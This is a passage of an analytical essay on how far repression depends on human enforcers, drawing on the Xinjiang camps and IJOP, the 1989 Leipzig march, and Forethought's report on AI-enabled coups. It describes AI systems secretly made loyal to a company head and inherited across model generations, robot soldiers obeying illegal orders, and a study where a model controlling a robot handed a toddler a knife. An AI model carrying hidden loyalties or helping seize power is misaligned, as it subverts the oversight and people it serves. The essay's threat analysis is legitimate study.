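That is somewhat more than the 200 million hours estimated earlier for all Soviet agitators, though the region had about an eighth of the Soviet population.

Many others were in camps. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* puts the number of people who have passed through them at more than a million. China publishes no figure, so researchers have relied on leaked documents, satellite images and interviews. The government says the camps were vocational training centers.

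A November 2017 manual, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), gives an idea of the staff a camp needed. It required camps to double-lock dormitory doors and cover every area with cameras. Each detainee had a fixed bed, class seat and place in line. Staff had to prevent escapes during lessons, meals, baths and toilet breaks, and somebody had to accompany and watch any detainee who had to leave because of illness. Camps scored detainees on how their thinking had changed, and normally had to hold them for at least a year.

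Nobody has been able to measure how many detainees came to believe what they were taught. Those still in Xinjiang can't speak freely, and those who have described the camps from abroad are mostly people who wanted to leave, like Lifton's Chinese subjects.

### From a flag to a camp

The police in Xinjiang use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works. The organization obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform and, with the Berlin security firm Cure53, reverse-engineered it to see what information it collected.

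The platform combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' own reports. It flags behavior that breaks its rules, such as using a phone registered to another person, using more electricity than normal, or leaving one's home area without permission. It then alerts a local official, who has to visit or question the person and enter the answers in the app. The app also scores officials on completing these tasks, so their superiors can see who is falling behind.

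An official who investigates an alert about a family's electricity use might find that they have bought a heater. But officials could also send the people they investigated to a camp. A bulletin in the *China Cables* covers one week in June 2017, when the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of the list.

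They can't have investigated these cases very carefully. At 40 hours per person, as in the earlier example of false alarms, investigating everyone on the list would have taken about 650 investigators a year. Detaining people on weak evidence avoided most of that work, but with one guard on duty for every 50 detainees, that week's arrivals alone would have required about 1,800 guards.

### Did the software save work?

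The system compared millions of people's phones, journeys and electricity bills, which the police could not have done by hand. But nobody had been doing that work before, and the results gave officials more people to visit, question and hold. Officials also had to collect much of the information themselves, by going from door to door with the app.

The hiring and the software arrived at about the same time, under the same party secretary, so the software may not have caused the hiring. The government might have hired just as many police without the software and detained people by quota or on the word of informants. But in Xinjiang, a government with good surveillance technology and plenty of money still thought it needed hundreds of thousands more people to act on what it learned.

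Physical control may not need people permanently. When the Associated Press reporter Dake Kang visited Xinjiang for *Terror & tourism* (2021), many of the checkpoints and armored vehicles had gone, but people were still afraid. After a campaign of mass detention, seeing a camera may be enough to remind people what could happen to them, much as the Securitate relied on fear. But the fear in Xinjiang began with arrests made by people.

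Software can also provide a weaker form of custody without a cell. The platform restricted some people to their home areas and alerted the police if they passed a checkpoint elsewhere. A government that also takes away passports and blocks foreign websites can cut people off from other opinions while they live at home and pay for their own food. This takes far fewer guards than a camp, but it can't make people study for ten hours a day or stop them from talking to their families at night.

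### When enforcers refuse

Guards and soldiers can disobey orders, and they are most likely to disobey an order to shoot civilians. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's Communist government. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men were ready to stop the protests, if necessary with weapons in hand.

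In *The Collapse* (2014), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte describes how the authorities gave way. Some militiamen and conscripts did not want to fight people from their own city, and some militiamen had refused to turn out. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, for instructions, and Krenz promised to call back. With the crowd approaching and no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg and the police chief pulled their forces back. Most of the marchers had gone past by the time Krenz called, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

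The 8,000 did not mutiny, and we can't tell from this episode how many of them would have fired. Being outnumbered almost nine to one would have worried any commander, but Hackenberg also didn't know whether his forces would obey. If he had given the order and they had refused, the government would have lost control of them as well as the street.

A few people refusing can't stop a ruler who can find enough others to obey. Earlier that year in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced and court-martialed him, and other units carried out the order.

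*‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (2019), by Austin Ramzy and Chris Buckley in the New York Times, describes a county official in Xinjiang named Wang Yongzhi, who built two large detention centers and put 20,000 people in them. He later released more than 7,000 on his own authority, partly because he worried that the detentions would damage the economy and his career. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations of party members in Xinjiang for failures in the campaign, over twenty times as many as the year before. Using people as enforcers therefore creates more work, since somebody has to watch them too.

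We know about Wang because someone inside the Chinese political establishment leaked 403 pages of documents to the newspaper. Each additional person who handles such documents might leak them.

### Soldiers that never refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its report starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others, since an army needs soldiers, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs workers. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all this work, that person would no longer need anyone's support to take power or to keep it. (Amodei makes a similar point about autocracies in the essay discussed at the start.)

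The report describes three ways this could happen:

- A leader openly replaces people with AI that follows his orders. In one scenario, a country in a crisis quickly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots follow some illegal orders.
- The head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. Those systems help to build the next generation, which inherits the same loyalty, and eventually the army buys them.
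- A few people have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A coup might not require control of the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

The main objection is that none of this is possible yet. Forethought acknowledges this. It considers only AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It also expects armies to be cautious with autonomous weapons, and governments to face pressure to make AI obey the law as well as its commander. But it replies that competition with a rival country could rush them, and that a popular leader might push the safeguards aside.

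Machines also need power, spare parts, ammunition and software updates. Until robots can do that work too, mechanics and engineers could strike or sabotage the machines. A few hundred people at a depot might be able to stop thousands of drones. Replacing soldiers would therefore reduce the number of people a ruler depends on long before it removed the need for people entirely. Those who remained might be easier to pay and watch, but each could cause more trouble.

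A ruler would also have to trust whoever built the machines. Robots that are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive are as dangerous to a dictator as to a democracy, because they could turn on the dictator.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that independent experts examine AI systems for secret loyalties. These measures suit a democracy that wants to protect itself, but a dictator has little reason to adopt the ones that would limit his own power.

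Loyal machines might make indoctrination less important to a ruler. Governments have tried to convince people partly because they needed them to work, fight and inform on others. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience could become useless once AI workers can replace the people who take part. Such a ruler could ignore what the public thinks, though he might still want to be admired.

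### What robots can do

Robots are improving quickly, but the best evidence still comes from household and factory tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models' control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep their notes. They then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

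The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without moving a package it was supposed to leave alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra always played the right tune on a toy piano. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and they got none of the laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots have done well at narrower work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Humanoids using this model sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The project was still a proof of concept.

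Progress in robotics has sped up a great deal. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of robot tasks and measures the share that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Robots remain slow, and most of the tasks that use real robots are unsolved. Three months is a short period from which to predict a year, but if the recent pace continued that long, Playground calculates that the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, for about $12 each.

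None of these tests involved people who resist, hide or try to break the robot, and an arrest may involve all three. Guarding a corridor is easier, since a robot that can walk and see could patrol it and call for help. Feeding people is more like loading a dishwasher than making an arrest. Killing needs less dexterity than any other part of physical control, and a drone can threaten a crowd without handling anyone. So machines might be able to suppress a protest well before they could run a camp.

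Price could delay them too. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and might eventually cost less than $1. For a guard post that is never empty, that gives:

| Who guards the post | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six people at $630 a month | about $45,000 |
| One robot at $18 an hour | about $158,000 |
| One robot at $1 an hour | about $8,800 |

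Even if today's robots could do the job, poorly paid guards would be cheaper. If the cost of a robot fell to $1 an hour, it would be about a fifth of the cost of the guards. A ruler who feared a mutiny might pay extra for robots long before then.

### Could the AI refuse?

If machines take over from guards and analysts, an AI model or its developer might refuse orders, as people sometimes do. The best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. The company supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and military planning but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

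The department wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection on weapons was mostly practical, because he considered current models too unreliable. According to Fortune (2026), the department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, and the two sides may have meant different things by those words.

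The department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case about a different legal rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defense work, Huamani (2026) writes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

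According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. So an AI can already refuse its government users. But the court accepted these refusals as part of the case for removing Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary.

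Anthropic's refusal kept its product out of some uses, but could not stop the department from using other AI for them. Common Dreams reported in February that the department had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google. Amodei had offered to help the department move smoothly to another supplier. The army in Beijing got around General Xu in much the same way, and replacing a supplier is easier than finding thousands of willing soldiers.

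Courts, contracts and publicity gave Anthropic some protection, since it could refuse in public and sue the government. A company in China that refused the police would have much less protection. A government can also avoid asking any company, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without permission and retrain it to refuse less. Published models tend to be somewhat behind the best private ones, but the estimate for reading everyone's messages was based on a small, cheap model. Commanding an army of robots might require a much better model, so developers' refusals would probably matter more there.

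A model may also fail to refuse when it doesn't understand what it is doing. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first described in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so such accidents would be much rarer in ordinary use. But a robot guard that misread what was happening in a cell could take part in abuse it would have refused if someone had described it in words.

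Human refusal is hard to predict. Hackenberg could not find out in advance what 8,000 men would do, and each might have been influenced by the man next to him. A government could test an AI model in thousands of simulations of the Leipzig protest before giving it a weapon, and retrain it until it always fired. A parliament or court with the power to demand such a test could use it to check that the model always refused.
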